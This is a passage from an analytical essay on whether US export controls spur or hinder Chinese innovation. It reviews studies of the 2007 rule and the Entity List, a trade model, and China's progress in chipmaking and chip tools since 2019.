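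Liu and colleagues used difference-in-differences to compare how importers of the restricted goods and importers of the dropped goods changed after 2007. The rest of Chinese industry would have been a misleading comparison group, because firms that import advanced equipment tend to differ from firms that do not. Importers of the dropped goods are a closer match because US officials had considered restricting those goods too. The study compared firms within the same county and allowed those with more research, patents or sales growth before 2007 to follow a different path. Research and patenting in the two groups had moved roughly in parallel before the rule.

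Still, the Bureau did not choose the 18 goods at random. It dropped goods that had limited military use, sold in large volumes and were easy to find elsewhere, and it gave extra weight to whether China already made them. Firms that imported such goods may have had less reason to develop their own. The two lists also lean towards different industries. The controlled goods include telecoms equipment, computers and aircraft engines, while the dropped goods include textile machinery, laboratory reagents and test instruments. If patenting in Chinese electronics grew faster after 2007 for other reasons, the comparison would overstate the rule's effect. The main estimates allow for separate changes over time in each county, but not in each industry. The results barely changed when Liu and colleagues adjusted for each industry's trade, tariffs and market concentration.

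Other flaws probably make the estimated effect too small. Customs codes are much broader than the Bureau's list. The list covered bearings that work above 300°C and machine tools accurate to within 9 microns, but the matching codes include all ball bearings and many ordinary lathes, and the treated list includes headphones. Many treated firms therefore never bought anything the rule restricted, which would normally dilute a real effect. Importers of the dropped goods had also seen those goods on a draft list, so some may have looked for substitutes in case officials changed their minds.

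### How far imports fell

After 2007, the chance that a treated firm imported controlled goods from the United States in a given year fell by 18.2 percentage points, compared with an average of 27% before. The value of those imports fell by 89.5%. Imports of controlled goods from all countries fell by 55.4%, so imports from other countries did not make up for the loss.

Liu and colleagues' definition of the groups probably exaggerates these falls. A factory that bought one American lathe in 2004 counts as treated, but it might well have bought none in 2009 even without the rule. Firms in the comparison group had by definition imported no controlled goods before 2007, so their imports of them could not fall. The estimate would therefore show some decline even if the rule had no effect. Treated firms also became 3.8 percentage points less likely to import controlled goods from countries other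 than the United States, although some other governments had said they would not adopt similar controls.

A separate analysis largely avoids this problem by comparing controlled goods with dropped goods, product by product. The chance of importing a controlled good from the United States fell by 5 percentage points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The value of imports fell by an estimated 43% or so from the United States and about 50% from all countries, using the formula that Liu and colleagues apply elsewhere. Both falls are significant only at the 10% level, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least this strong up to one time in ten. The analysis covers only 77 products, so a more precise estimate was unlikely. Imports of the controlled goods probably fell, but the size of the fall is uncertain.

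Foreign suppliers have responded differently to some later controls. Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026), in *Throwing sand in the chips*, found that exports of chipmaking equipment from the European Union, Japan and Singapore rose after the United States unilaterally restricted semiconductor sales to China. Chinese firms that can switch to equipment from these suppliers have less need to develop their own.

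### More research and more patents

The table shows how treated firms changed relative to the comparison group. Active inventors are the people named on a firm's patent applications in a given year.

| Measure | Share of firms with any, before 2007 | Change in that share | Change in amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research spending | 32% | +3.6 points | +49.1% |
| All patent applications | 12% | +2.8 points | +41.3% |
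| Applications related to controlled goods | 2% | +1.1 points | +65.1% |
| Applications on other subjects | 12% | +2.9 points | +41.6% |
| Active inventors | 14% | +2.3 points | +30.4% |

Research and patenting both rose soon after the rule and stayed higher until the data end in 2013. Private firms drove the increase, but the sample has too few state-owned firms to say much about them. Firms that had applied for patents before 2007 responded more strongly than those that had not. Firms that did not export raised their research spending but showed no increase in patenting.

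The percentages in the last column need careful handling. Economists often use logarithms to estimate percentage changes, but zero has no logarithm, and most of these firms reported no research spending in a typical year. Liu and colleagues used the inverse hyperbolic sine, a function that behaves like a logarithm for large numbers and equals zero at zero. Chen and Roth (2022), in *Logs with zeros?*, show that results from such functions depend on the units of measurement whenever a policy moves some firms from zero to a positive amount. An increase from zero can't be expressed as a percentage, so the choice of unit determines how much it affects the estimate.

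Liu and colleagues' estimate for research spending is 0.395 on the transformed scale, which they convert to 49.1%. By Chen and Roth's approximation, measuring the same spending in a unit a thousand times smaller would add about ln(1000) × 0.036, or 0.25, to the estimate and raise the percentage to roughly 90%. Patents have a natural unit, but the estimated percentage effect on them still depends on how much weight the transformation gives to a firm's first patent.

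The changes in the shares of firms doing research and applying for patents don't have this problem, and they are smaller. In a typical year after 2007, about three or four more of every 100 treated firms did some research than would have otherwise, and about three more applied for a patent.

Most of the extra patent applications were unrelated to the controlled goods. Related applications rose by a larger percentage, but from a much lower level, and on the transformed scale the increase in unrelated applications was more than three times as large. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that firms adapted in many ways, for example by changing their products, as well as replacing what they had lost. This is plausible, but unrelated applications could also have risen because treated firms were becoming more inventive for reasons unconnected with the rule. Hanlon's evidence from the British cotton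 shortage is less open to this alternative explanation, because the increase there was concentrated in machines that suited Indian cotton.

### Other comparisons, and the worry about copying

Liu and colleagues tried two other ways of choosing the comparison firms. They first paired each treated firm with one that had very similar sales, capital, employment, productivity, research and patents before 2007. The estimated increase in patenting remained, but the estimated effect on research spending shrank to about a quarter of its original size and was no longer statistically significant. The paired firms were unusually inventive. About 83% of them already reported research spending in a typical year before 2007, so few could start spending on research after the rule.

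Liu and colleagues also used a synthetic version of difference-in-differences, which weights the comparison firms so that together they track the treated firms as closely as possible before 2007. The method needs data on every firm in every year, which cut the sample by about two thirds. The amount spent on research still rose significantly. The effect on total patent applications was about half as large as in the main results and no longer significant, which they attribute mainly to the smaller sample.

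The increase in research spending is uncertain under one check, and the increase in total patenting under the other. Only patent applications related to the controlled goods rose significantly in every version of both checks, though in one version only at the 10% level. This result matters most for the argument about whether export controls backfire, because the United States was trying to withhold those technologies.

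Some of the patents might describe foreign technology that Chinese firms had copied. To check, Liu and colleagues counted only the invention patents that China's patent office later granted. Since 2008, Chinese law has required examiners to compare an application with technology known anywhere in the world, so they should reject a copy of a published foreign patent. Granted patents also rose after 2007, with no sign of an earlier upward trend, which makes simple copying an unlikely explanation. The check cannot detect firms that built on stolen, unpublished know-how. Copying would still concern the country imposing the controls, because a target that copied the technology successfully would have it despite the controls.

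### Suppliers of the missing goods

If American goods become harder to buy, Chinese makers of similar goods can expect more orders. Liu and colleagues found that these firms' patent applications related to the controlled goods rose by 361%.

The percentage is so large because the starting level was very low. Before 2007, the average supplier filed about 0.02 related applications a year, and the rule added about 0.07. A group of 100 suppliers would have gone from about 2 applications a year to about 9. Across all 1,321 treated suppliers, the increase was roughly 90 applications a year. These could still matter if a few of them covered important parts of a machine, but a patent count can't show whether they did.

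The suppliers' research spending and total patenting did not clearly rise. They may have moved engineers from other projects to the controlled goods, as Acemoglu's theory of directed research would predict when relative rewards change. Part of the result may also come from how Liu and colleagues chose the suppliers. The treated suppliers belonged to industries that make the controlled goods, and the comparison suppliers to industries that make the dropped ones. If a machine-tool maker patents more for any reason, many of its new patents will concern machine tools.

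The supplier records are another weakness. Liu and colleagues identified suppliers from tax invoices, which are available only from 2014, and applied that network to 2000–2013. Suppose two Chinese firms tried to make a substitute for an American bearing after 2007, and one patented its design and was selling to a treated firm by 2014, while the other gave up. Only the first would appear among the treated suppliers, which would make the response look stronger than it was.

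Other research gives some support to the finding. In *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling*, Han, Jiang and Mei (2026) found that firms upstream of Chinese companies under US sanctions responded with higher productivity and more original innovation.

### Lower sales and an open question about productivity

Although treated firms did more research, their sales fell by 3.4% and their capital by 5.7% relative to the comparison group. The fall in sales is significant only at the 10% level, while the fall in capital is significant at the 5% level. Profits, employment and spending on inputs showed no clear change. In a broader study of the separation of American and Chinese technology, Han and colleagues similarly found that Chinese firms patented more but earned less, which they describe as reinventing the wheel.

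A firm's sales can fall while its patents increase. A factory that loses access to a good American machine may have to redesign its process just to keep making the same product. Its managers report more research and its engineers apply for patents, but the firm is still worse off than when it could buy the machine, and the extra research partly reflects that harm.

Research can also take years to pay off, and because the sales figure is an average for 2007 to 2013, a loss in the early years could hide a later recovery. The figures also don't show whether firms became more productive. Sales fell by less than capital but seem to have fallen by more than employment, which would mean slightly more sales per unit of capital and slightly less per worker. Liu and colleagues calculated firms' pre-2007 productivity to pair them, but they report no estimate of how the rule changed it. They leave open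 whether the response lasted, and whether it led to real technological upgrading or substantial productivity gains.

The 2007 rule probably increased effort on the controlled technologies. Firms whose imports it restricted, and their suppliers, put more work into these technologies than similar firms whose imports stayed unrestricted. This may not hold for harsher controls, since the 2007 rule left most civilian sales legal and some studies of firms on the Entity List have found less patenting. Liu and colleagues offer no direct evidence on cost or quality.

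The study compares affected firms with firms that kept access to imports, as the third test requires, but it could do so only for innovative effort and overall business results. To show a full backfire in machine tools, for example, a researcher would also need to know when Chinese factories could make one accurate to within 9 microns, what it cost them, and whether they got there sooner than they would have if American machines had still been on sale.

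## Chinese firms placed on the US Entity List

The Entity List can cut a firm off from everything that US export regulations cover, whereas the 2007 rule restricted only certain goods, and only for military uses. *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number of Chinese firms on the list grew from 3 in 2010 to 345 in 2022, and that listed firms went on to patent less. Other researchers found that such firms patented more, or that their research spending did not change.

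### Fewer patents after listing

Cao and colleagues searched a worldwide patent database for Chinese firms on the Entity List and found 182, counting subsidiaries. They estimated the effect of listings from 2013 to 2019 with difference-in-differences, matching each listed firm with unlisted firms in the same industry with similar patenting records. The two groups' patenting had followed similar trends before the listings.

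Cao and colleagues found that, after listing, firms applied for 9.9% fewer patents than the comparison firms. The drop was 14.0% when they weighted patents by how often later patents cited them. Applications to the US and European patent offices, or through the international patent system, fell by 15.7%.

The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. A newer method, which never compares newly listed firms with firms already on the list, gives a fall of about 24% in total applications. Both estimates use the logarithm of a firm's patents plus one, so they have the weakness Chen and Roth identified in the research on the 2007 rule. A statistical model for counts, which doesn't need this transformation, also shows a decline.

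The 14.0% figure may overstate the loss of quality. Cao and colleagues measured quality only from patents filed abroad, where citation records are better. A listed firm that expects to lose foreign customers has less reason to file patents in those customers' countries, so its measured quality could fall even if its inventions were as good as before.

Total patent applications fell by less than 1% at the strongest innovators, those in the top tenth of their industry by past patents and their citations, compared with 15% at other listed firms.

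### Losing American co-inventors

Between 2002 and 2012, about a third of the patents that Chinese applicants obtained abroad had an American co-inventor. Listing a firm makes such collaboration harder, because an American engineer may need a licence to share technical knowledge with it.

Cao and colleagues found that Chinese firms had fewer American inventors per patent after being placed on the Entity List. The number of European inventors fell about a third as much, and the number from Japan, South Korea and other advanced Asian economies did not clearly change. Among Chinese firms not on the list, those that worked with more Americans also patented more, and this correlation was weaker for European partners.

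The decline in patenting came entirely from firms that had worked with Americans before they were listed. Their applications fell by about 19%, while applications from listed firms without American partners rose by an estimated 56%. Almost all of that rise came from firms patenting in years when they would otherwise have filed nothing. In the years when firms without American partners did patent, the number of patents they filed showed no clear change.

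This is good evidence that firms with American partners suffered more, but weaker evidence that they did so because they lost those partners. Such firms probably also bought more American equipment and sold more abroad, so listing would have hurt them in other ways. From 2018, the US Justice Department's China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage, also discouraged joint research. Cao and colleagues controlled for industry-wide changes, but their equation has no separate term for a decline among all Chinese firms with American partners, listed or not.

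### Studies that found more research

Liu, Ruan and Zheng (2025), in *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, studied 46 companies that were traded on Chinese stock exchanges when they were added to the Entity List. They compared them with other publicly traded companies, using data up to 2023. The companies added to the Entity List raised their annual research spending by an estimated 195 million to 248 million yuan, a large increase for a group that spent 684 million on average. They also applied for and obtained more patents, but their profitability showed no clear change.

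Some of the estimated increase in patents may be a difference that existed before listing, because the main equation accounts for differences between industries and between years, but not between individual companies. Listed companies filed an average of 10.3 applications a year for invention patents, the most demanding Chinese category, while other companies filed 4.8. A separate analysis that follows companies before and after listing also points to an increase, but Liu, Ruan and Zheng describe the whole paper as "very preliminary".

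*Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) also studied publicly traded companies, but matched each one on the Entity List with a company that had similar productivity, capital, state ownership and subsidies. Research spending did not clearly change in the year a company was added to the list or the year after.

Hayakawa and Yang suspect that some earlier studies mistook shrinking companies for more innovative ones, because those studies measured research spending as a share of total assets. They estimate that companies' assets fell by 6% after listing. If a company has assets of 1,000 million yuan and spends 50 million on research, a 6% fall in assets raises the ratio from 5.0% to 5.3% without any extra research. However, the fall in assets was not statistically significant when they used a second method, so this may not be the full explanation.

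Government subsidies to companies on the Entity List rose by about 23%. The increase went mainly to companies whose suppliers faced a presumption of denial when applying for export licenses, while companies whose suppliers faced case-by-case review built up their inventories instead. Without the subsidies, listing might well have reduced research. Sales per worker also rose, which could mean lower costs, but a company can also raise that figure by cutting staff.

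| Study | Listed firms | Period | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | 182 in worldwide patent records | Listings of 2013–2019 | Patent applications at any office | Down 9.9%, or 14.0% weighted by citations |
| Liu, Ruan and Zheng | 46 publicly traded companies | Up to 2023 | Research spending and patents in a Chinese company database | Both up |
| Hayakawa and Yang | Publicly traded companies, including members of listed groups | 2015–2022 | Research spending | No clear change |

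The results conflict less than they seem to. Publicly traded companies tend to be large, so they may resemble the strong innovators whose patenting hardly fell in Cao and colleagues' study. A company can also maintain its research budget but produce fewer inventions because it has lost its best partners. Hayakawa and Yang have the most convincing evidence on spending, because they compared similar companies and measured spending directly. For much the same reason, I put more weight on Cao and colleagues for patents. Together, the two studies suggest that listing did not raise the average listed firm's research spending and probably reduced its patenting.

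Both studies may understate the effect because they counted many subsidiaries and sister companies as listed. Hayakawa and Yang point out that the licence requirement did not automatically extend to such companies.

Huawei, the best-known firm on the Entity List, has no publicly traded shares, so the two stock-market studies leave it out. Its research spending rose by 23% between 2019, when it was added to the list, and 2022. It had risen by 70% between 2015 and 2018, so the later increase does not prove that being on the list made Huawei put more effort into research.

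### Gains among suppliers

Investors seem to have expected the listed firms' Chinese suppliers to take orders from their American suppliers. Liu, Ruan and Zheng found that, relative to the market, shares in the Chinese suppliers rose by about 3.5% and shares in the American suppliers fell by 2.7% in the 11 trading days around each announcement.

Cao and colleagues used patent citations to identify upstream fields, whose inventions other fields build on. They labelled 40 fields as sanctioned because listed firms were important in them. An upstream field that received a tenth of its citations from sanctioned fields produced about 5% more patents after the listings than it otherwise would have, but high-technology patents did not increase. Downstream fields, which rely on inventions from the sanctioned ones, lost about as much as upstream fields gained. Unlisted firms in the sanctioned fields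 filed about 7% fewer patents, although they and the comparison firms had not been equally active beforehand.

The evidence from actual sales is mixed. Liu, Ruan and Zheng write in their abstract that upstream suppliers patented more, but their detailed estimates show that direct suppliers patented less and only their wider industries patented more. Those industries also raised their research spending. Direct suppliers may have patented less because they already had the listed firm's business, while their rivals had to develop something new to win some of it.

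After the 2007 rule, too, upstream suppliers applied for more patents related to the restricted goods. Han, Jiang and Mei conclude from such spillovers that restricting one part of an innovation network can stimulate innovation in others, so the effect on the whole country is hard to predict from the effect on the target.

### Why the 2007 rule had a different effect

Importers affected by the 2007 rule did more research and applied for more patents, unlike the average listed firm in Cao and colleagues' study. This is probably mainly because the two controls restricted different things. A factory that could no longer buy an American machine tool in 2008 could usually still work with American engineers, while a listed firm risks losing access to both.

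The firms also differed. Cao and colleagues included only firms with at least three years of patenting. In a typical year, only about one in eight importers under the 2007 rule applied for a patent, so few can have had American co-inventors to lose. They may have been more like the listed firms without American partners, which became more likely to patent.

The studies also measured innovation differently. The study of the 2007 rule reports no citation-weighted results, and its main check on quality counts patents granted by the Chinese patent office. A firm that files more patents at home and fewer influential ones abroad would look more innovative in that study but less innovative in Cao and colleagues'.

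Timing may also matter. Researchers followed the 2007 firms until 2013, but most of the Chinese firms on the Entity List were added in 2018 or later, and Cao and colleagues' patent data end in 2021, which leaves little time for a recovery to appear. Timing can't be the whole explanation, though, because patenting rose soon after the 2007 rule.

### A model of both countries

Comparisons between firms cannot show the effect of export controls on whole countries, so Ma and colleagues estimated it with a model of world trade. In the model, export controls affect technology by reducing the knowledge that China gains from American goods and by changing the size of the market that researchers in each country can expect to serve.

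To estimate the first effect, Ma and colleagues measured how often one country's patents cite another's as trade between the two grows. Trade and citations could both rise simply because a country is becoming more advanced, so the researchers used changes in trade that had other causes, such as improvements in air transport that helped some pairs of countries more than others. In their main estimate, a 10% increase in trade leads to about 3% more citations.

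They then simulated a 30% tax on American exports to China in six industries that make dual-use goods. The table shows the long-run results for four of those industries.

| Industry | Research in China | Technology in China | Research in the US | Technology in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers and electronics | −1.2% | −2.2% | −1.1% | −0.1% |
| Chemicals | +0.8% | −0.9% | −2.2% | −0.4% |
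| Machinery | +0.4% | −0.7% | −2.0% | −0.4% |
| Aircraft, ships and trains | +7.2% | +0.8% | −4.2% | −0.8% |

In chemicals and machinery, Chinese firms do more research because they face less American competition, but the extra research does not make up for the knowledge they lose. In computers and electronics, the industry closest to the present dispute, research also falls. The control leaves Chinese technology ahead in only one of the six industries (aircraft, ships and trains), which would be a full backfire. This gain becomes a loss when the tax is 100%.

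These effects are small. With wages and input prices unchanged, a 2.2% fall in the model's measure of technology raises the average cost of Chinese electronics by about 0.4%. Real income falls by 0.39% in China and 0.06% in the United States. In the 2026 version, Ma and colleagues again find that controls slow technical progress in both countries.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that trade spreads knowledge. In a simplified version of the model without this effect, export controls improve the target's technology. The simulation also leaves out any increase in Chinese subsidies, and it treats export controls as a tax that raises revenue for the US government. Real licensing rules raise none, so the cost to the United States could be higher than in the model.

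### The cost to American research

*Decoupling Risks* (2025), by ITIF, a Washington think tank that studies technology policy, projects large revenue losses for US chipmakers if they lose access to China's commercial market, which could lead them to spend less on research. CSIS found no harm to innovation in its sample of firms. Both could be right, because CSIS looked at the effect of controls so far, while ITIF considered a much wider break between the two economies.

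Not all such losses come directly from US controls. After the Chinese government barred the American memory-chip maker Micron's products from critical infrastructure in 2023, Micron decided to stop supplying server chips to China.

Cao and colleagues found no overall change in patenting among American firms in the sanctioned fields. Patenting fell by between 5% and 6% at firms that had worked with Chinese inventors but rose at firms that had not. Liu, Ruan and Zheng studied the listed firms' American suppliers, which had more to lose. The suppliers' revenue fell while the share of it they spent on research stayed about the same, so their research budgets probably fell too.

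The suppliers' patents also became less valuable and attracted fewer citations. Liu, Ruan and Zheng measured a patent's value by how much the company's share price rose when it received the patent. A patent is worth less to a company that has lost some of its customers, so the fall in value may not mean that the suppliers' inventions got worse. The fall in citations is harder to explain by lost customers.

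So far, the harm seems to fall on American firms with close ties to China rather than on American innovation as a whole. It could spread if the controls cover more products or if China retaliates further.

### How much China still relies on American knowledge

If listing hurts Chinese innovation mainly by cutting off American knowledge, the harm should shrink as China produces more knowledge of its own. In *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation*, Chen and Esposito traced the science behind Chinese patents by matching scientific phrases in 6.4 million patents with the same phrases in earlier research papers. In 2000, 1% of the matches were with papers from China and 32% with papers from the United States. China's share overtook the American share in 2021, and by 2025 China's had reached 26% while the American share had fallen to 17%.

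Other countries still account for nearly three quarters of the matches. Of the phrases that were more than ten years old when they appeared in a Chinese patent in 2025, 41% had first appeared in American research and only 3% in Chinese research. Of the newer phrases, 46% had first appeared in Chinese research and 12% in American research. Restricting access can do little to stop Chinese scientists from using the ideas behind the older phrases, because they already know them.

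Cao and colleagues' results also suggest that the loss of knowledge is becoming less important. Listing did less harm in industries whose patents cited more Chinese inventions. Their estimates imply that the harm would disappear once about 60% of an industry's citations went to Chinese patents, and the average industry was probably a few percentage points short of that. This rough calculation suggests that a firm listed today might lose less than a similar firm listed in 2015. American co-inventors had also been growing less important to Chinese patenting since 2012, well before most of the listings.

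The wider dispute has affected knowledge flows very differently across fields. *Sino-US S&T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined patent applications between China and other countries from 2015 to 2020, sorted into about 39,000 technology fields. It found no significant overall effect on flows between China and the United States, but severe harm in a limited number of fields, particularly those that relied on basic science and those where China was already close to the American level. Cao and colleagues, however, found that listed firms lost less in industries where China was close behind. Knowledge flows may have fallen most in the fields where Chinese firms could best manage without them.

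But export controls restrict more than published science. A phrase that appears in both a patent and a paper does not show that the inventor learned anything from that paper, and papers convey little of the tacit knowledge needed to run a chip factory. In semiconductors, as in some other fields, Chinese patents now draw more on Chinese than on American research, yet Chinese chipmakers still bought most of their equipment from foreign firms in 2023.

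## Chinese chip factories and chipmaking tools since 2019

Lithography machines are the foreign equipment that Chinese chipmakers find hardest to replace. Only ASML makes the kind that uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and since 2019 the Dutch government has not let it sell any to China. Chinese factories have since made fairly advanced chips with older machines, but at a high cost. Chinese toolmakers have won a growing share of the market for simpler equipment.

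### How a chip is printed

A chip factory starts with a wafer, a polished disc of silicon usually 300 millimetres across, and builds circuits on it in layers. For each layer, machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film and project a pattern onto it. A chemical washes away part of the film, and other machines then etch the uncovered areas or deposit new material on them. A modern 7-nanometre chip goes through more than 80 of these lithography steps, according to Fedasiuk and Torres.

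The wavelength of the light limits how fine the pattern can be. The narrowest line a machine can print in dense rows is about a quarter of the wavelength divided by the numerical aperture, which measures how wide a cone of light the optics can handle. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. The best, called immersion machines, put water between the lens and the wafer to reach an aperture of 1.35, so their limit is about 36 nanometres. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, so even with a smaller aperture of 0.33 the limit is about 10 nanometres.

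"7-nanometre" is the name of a generation of chips, not a measurement. The finest wires in these chips are roughly 20 nanometres wide, with gaps of about the same size. An immersion machine can't print them all at once, but it can print every other wire and then the ones in between, a technique called multi-patterning. Each new pattern has to line up with the last to within a few nanometres, or neighbouring wires may touch.

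EUV machines avoid most of this repetition, but they are very hard to build. A laser vaporises 50,000 droplets of tin a second to produce the light. Almost every material absorbs this light, so the machine guides it with mirrors instead of lenses. Each machine has more than 100,000 parts and costs between $150 million and $400 million.

Multi-patterning was invented outside China. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that leads the world in contract chipmaking, used it for its first 7-nanometre chips in 2018 and then moved to EUV. SMIC, its largest Chinese counterpart, ordered an EUV machine in 2018 but never received it, and by 2022 was selling 7-nanometre chips made with DUV machines.

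### What the extra exposures cost

Multi-patterning keeps a factory's most expensive machines busy for longer. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that the dozen or so most critical layers need two to four exposures each, and that a Chinese factory uses one and a half to two times as many hours of lithography per wafer as TSMC does with EUV.

Each extra exposure is also another chance to ruin a chip. Exposing 12 layers twice instead of once adds 12 exposures, and exposing them four times adds 36. If each extra exposure spoils 1% of the chips that would otherwise have worked, 89% of those chips still work after 12 extra exposures and 70% after 36. If each spoils 3%, the figures are 69% and 33%.

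In April 2026 Fedasiuk and Torres cited estimates that SMIC's 5-nanometre process costs 40–50% more than TSMC's and has yields as low as 20%. To see what this could mean for a single chip, suppose a factory with EUV pays $10,000 to process a wafer that holds 60 large chips, 70% of which work. A factory with older machines pays 45% more, or $14,500.

| Factory | Yield | Good chips per wafer | Cost per good chip |
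|---|---|---|---|
| EUV | 70% | 42 | $238 |
| Older machines | 65% | 39 | $372 |
| Older machines | 40% | 24 | $604 |
| Older machines | 20% | 12 | $1,208 |

At a yield of 20%, a good chip costs five times as much as it does with EUV, mostly because of failed chips. Eliminating the extra wafer cost would cut the cost of a good chip by 31%, while raising the yield from 20% to 40% would halve it. The gap in the table is too large if the 40–50% estimate already includes some of the cost of failed chips.

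Yield is also the number outsiders know least about. In July 2025, Sohail reported a tipster's disputed claim in *SMIC's Current 5nm Yields Rumored To Be In The 60-70 Percent Range*. The claim may not contradict the 20% estimate, because large chips fail more often than small ones. If defects are spread randomly and 65% of phone-sized chips work, about 18% of chips four times as large will work.

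Costs can fall a long way when yield starts low. If SMIC took three years to raise its yield from 20% to 65%, its cost per good chip would fall at a continuous rate of 39% a year and still end up 56% above the EUV factory's. Chinese costs can therefore fall rapidly while an export control is still holding China back.

### What SMIC can make now

SMIC publishes no roadmap for its most advanced processes, so outsiders learn about them mainly by taking its chips apart. *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025), by TechInsights, a company that does this, reports that SMIC made the Kirin 9030 processor in a Huawei phone with a process called N+3. This process is an improved and more compact version of SMIC's 7-nanometre technology. TechInsights saw the chip as a key indicator of how close SMIC was to a true equivalent of 5 nanometres without EUV.

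In July, Lee (2026) reported in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* that the chip's components were more densely packed than before, but that it remained significantly less efficient than foreign rivals. Doing without EUV therefore burdens the chip's users as well as its maker, through higher electricity bills or shorter battery life.

Estimates of how many advanced wafers China makes differ by more than a factor of two. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometres and below as 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called the estimate conservative. But in February 2026 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei put the country's output below 20,000 a month, according to Tom's Hardware. Some of the gap may arise because the first figure is capacity and the second is output, though SMIC's factories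 as a whole were running at more than 90% of capacity.

China's plans are much larger. Nikkei's sources spoke of 100,000 wafers a month within one to two years, and some mentioned another 500,000 by 2030, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026). Improve the News quoted the bank UBS, which had heard of a target of 150,000 to 160,000 by the end of 2027. Targets are weak evidence, since China badly missed an earlier one for chips.

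For now, China lacks enough advanced chipmaking capacity to meet demand. Liang and Li (2026) argued in July, in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, that manufacturing was a more immediate constraint on China's AI chips than design. Central and local governments help allocate this capacity among chip designers, according to KrASIA's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output*. A second manufacturer, Hua Hong, can reportedly now make 7-nanometre chips too, but heise online expected it to make only several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, in *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*.

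### A campaign older than the controls

The Chinese government set up a national chip fund in 2014 and in 2015 announced Made in China 2025, a plan to upgrade the country's manufacturing. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* puts public funding for the effort at about $150 billion so far. The government wanted Chinese factories to supply 70% of the chips used in China by the end of 2025, but they supplied about 30%.

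Chinese toolmakers had also gained little from the money until the controls tightened. CSIS puts their share of the domestic market at only 10–15%, and says it stayed low through 2021 because few factories wanted their products. By its figures, the share reached 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025, above the plan's target of 30%.

The jump may be smaller than it looks. *The Chip War with China Is Failing* (2026), a commentary, gives a share of 13.6% for 2024, closer to the roughly 10% for 2023 in CSIS's own earlier study. The estimates may cover different kinds of equipment. Stockpiling could also distort the trend. For example, factories that fear new controls might buy $40 billion of foreign tools and $10 billion of Chinese ones in one year. If they buy $25 billion of foreign tools and another $10 billion of Chinese ones the next year, the Chinese share rises from 20% to 29% even though Chinese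 toolmakers' sales have not grown.

The main US controls on chipmaking came too late to explain most of the fall in China's chip output in 2022. CSIS notes that output fell by 9.8% that year "following the imposition of export controls", but Washington did not introduce the main controls until October.

### Why factories began to try Chinese tools

A new chipmaking tool improves mainly by running in a working factory, where engineers find its faults, but factory managers have little reason to try one. If a Chinese etching machine costs $2 million less than a foreign one but cuts output by 1% on a line that earns $100 million a month, the lost revenue cancels the savings within two months.

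Export controls change this calculation by adding a risk that the foreign machine, its spare parts or its repair engineers will one day be unavailable. The manager may then accept some losses now to have a tested Chinese alternative. Arad and Hillman's model includes the same insurance motive, but a chip factory may act on it without a subsidy because it would have to stop production if its foreign suppliers withdrew.

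CSIS argues that the controls may be aligning Chinese buyers with Chinese toolmakers, which decades of industrial policy could not do. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* similarly finds that the controls united companies and officials who had not been fully committed to giving up American technology. The Stimson Center's *The “Chokepoint” Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* argues more broadly that restricting a technology encourages buyers to design it out of their products.

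Besides YMTC's early removal of American suppliers, there is some direct evidence that Chinese factories have been designing out American equipment. Many American toolmakers told CSIS that their sales in China were still growing, but much more slowly than they would have otherwise.

If CSIS is right, the controls removed an obstacle that had held back Chinese tools. In Acemoglu's theory, a shortage can leave a country better off in this kind of case. CSIS's argument also explains why government money seems to have achieved more after the controls than before.

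But fear of the controls is not the only possible explanation. By the early 2020s Chinese toolmakers had done years of subsidised research, so their products were probably improving anyway. The government has also reportedly told firms to buy domestic chips and tools even when foreign ones are better, and telecoms operators to remove foreign chips from their networks by 2027. It was so far behind its target that it might have given such orders even without the controls. A firmer test would compare factories that feared losing their foreign tools with similar ones that did not, but perhaps few large Chinese chipmakers felt that safe.

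### What stock market listings can prove

TechRadar's *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* seemed to offer new evidence in September 2026. It summarised Morgan Stanley data, first reported by the South China Morning Post, on 229 companies that went public between 2022 and 2026 on Shanghai's Star Market, an exchange for technology firms. About one in five of those that listed in 2026 worked on technologies for which China depends on foreign suppliers, compared with fewer than one in ten in 2022. Of the 21 such companies in 2026, 19 had close ties to the chip supply chain.

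A company can sell shares to the public without having a competitive product. The data don't cover costs, quality, or how many Chinese factories have stopped importing these products, so they can't support the headline. They also start in 2022, three years after China lost access to EUV machines.

Chinese regulators also influence which companies can list. Deloitte, the accounting firm, notes that when they review companies, they emphasise fit with national strategy. In its report on the first half of 2026, Deloitte expected reforms and faster approvals to bring more "hard technology" firms to market. Global Times' *China's semiconductor companies speed up IPOs in 2026* (2026) attributes the rush of chip listings to demand for AI computing power, which would have raised investors' interest with or without controls.

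The listings are therefore reasonable evidence that more money is going to firms that make substitutes for imports, which is relevant to effort. TechRadar's suggestion that China might no longer need any American hardware goes far beyond the data.

### Older chips and the tools that make them

The case that Chinese costs are falling is strongest for chips of 28 nanometres and above, which go into cars, appliances and industrial equipment. CSIS reports that China's capacity for older chips grew four times as fast as world demand between 2014 and 2025 and is now about half of the global total. Chinese firms supply 40% of the country's equipment for etching and depositing thin films. One of them, Naura, reportedly supplies 60% of the furnaces for SMIC's 28-nanometre production.

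Suppliers of materials have also grown quickly. KrASIA's *China targets 70% advanced domestic silicon wafer use by 2026* cites Bernstein Research estimates that Chinese firms' share of world silicon wafer capacity rose from 3% in 2020 to about 28% in 2025. By then, China could meet about half of its own demand for 300-millimetre wafers.

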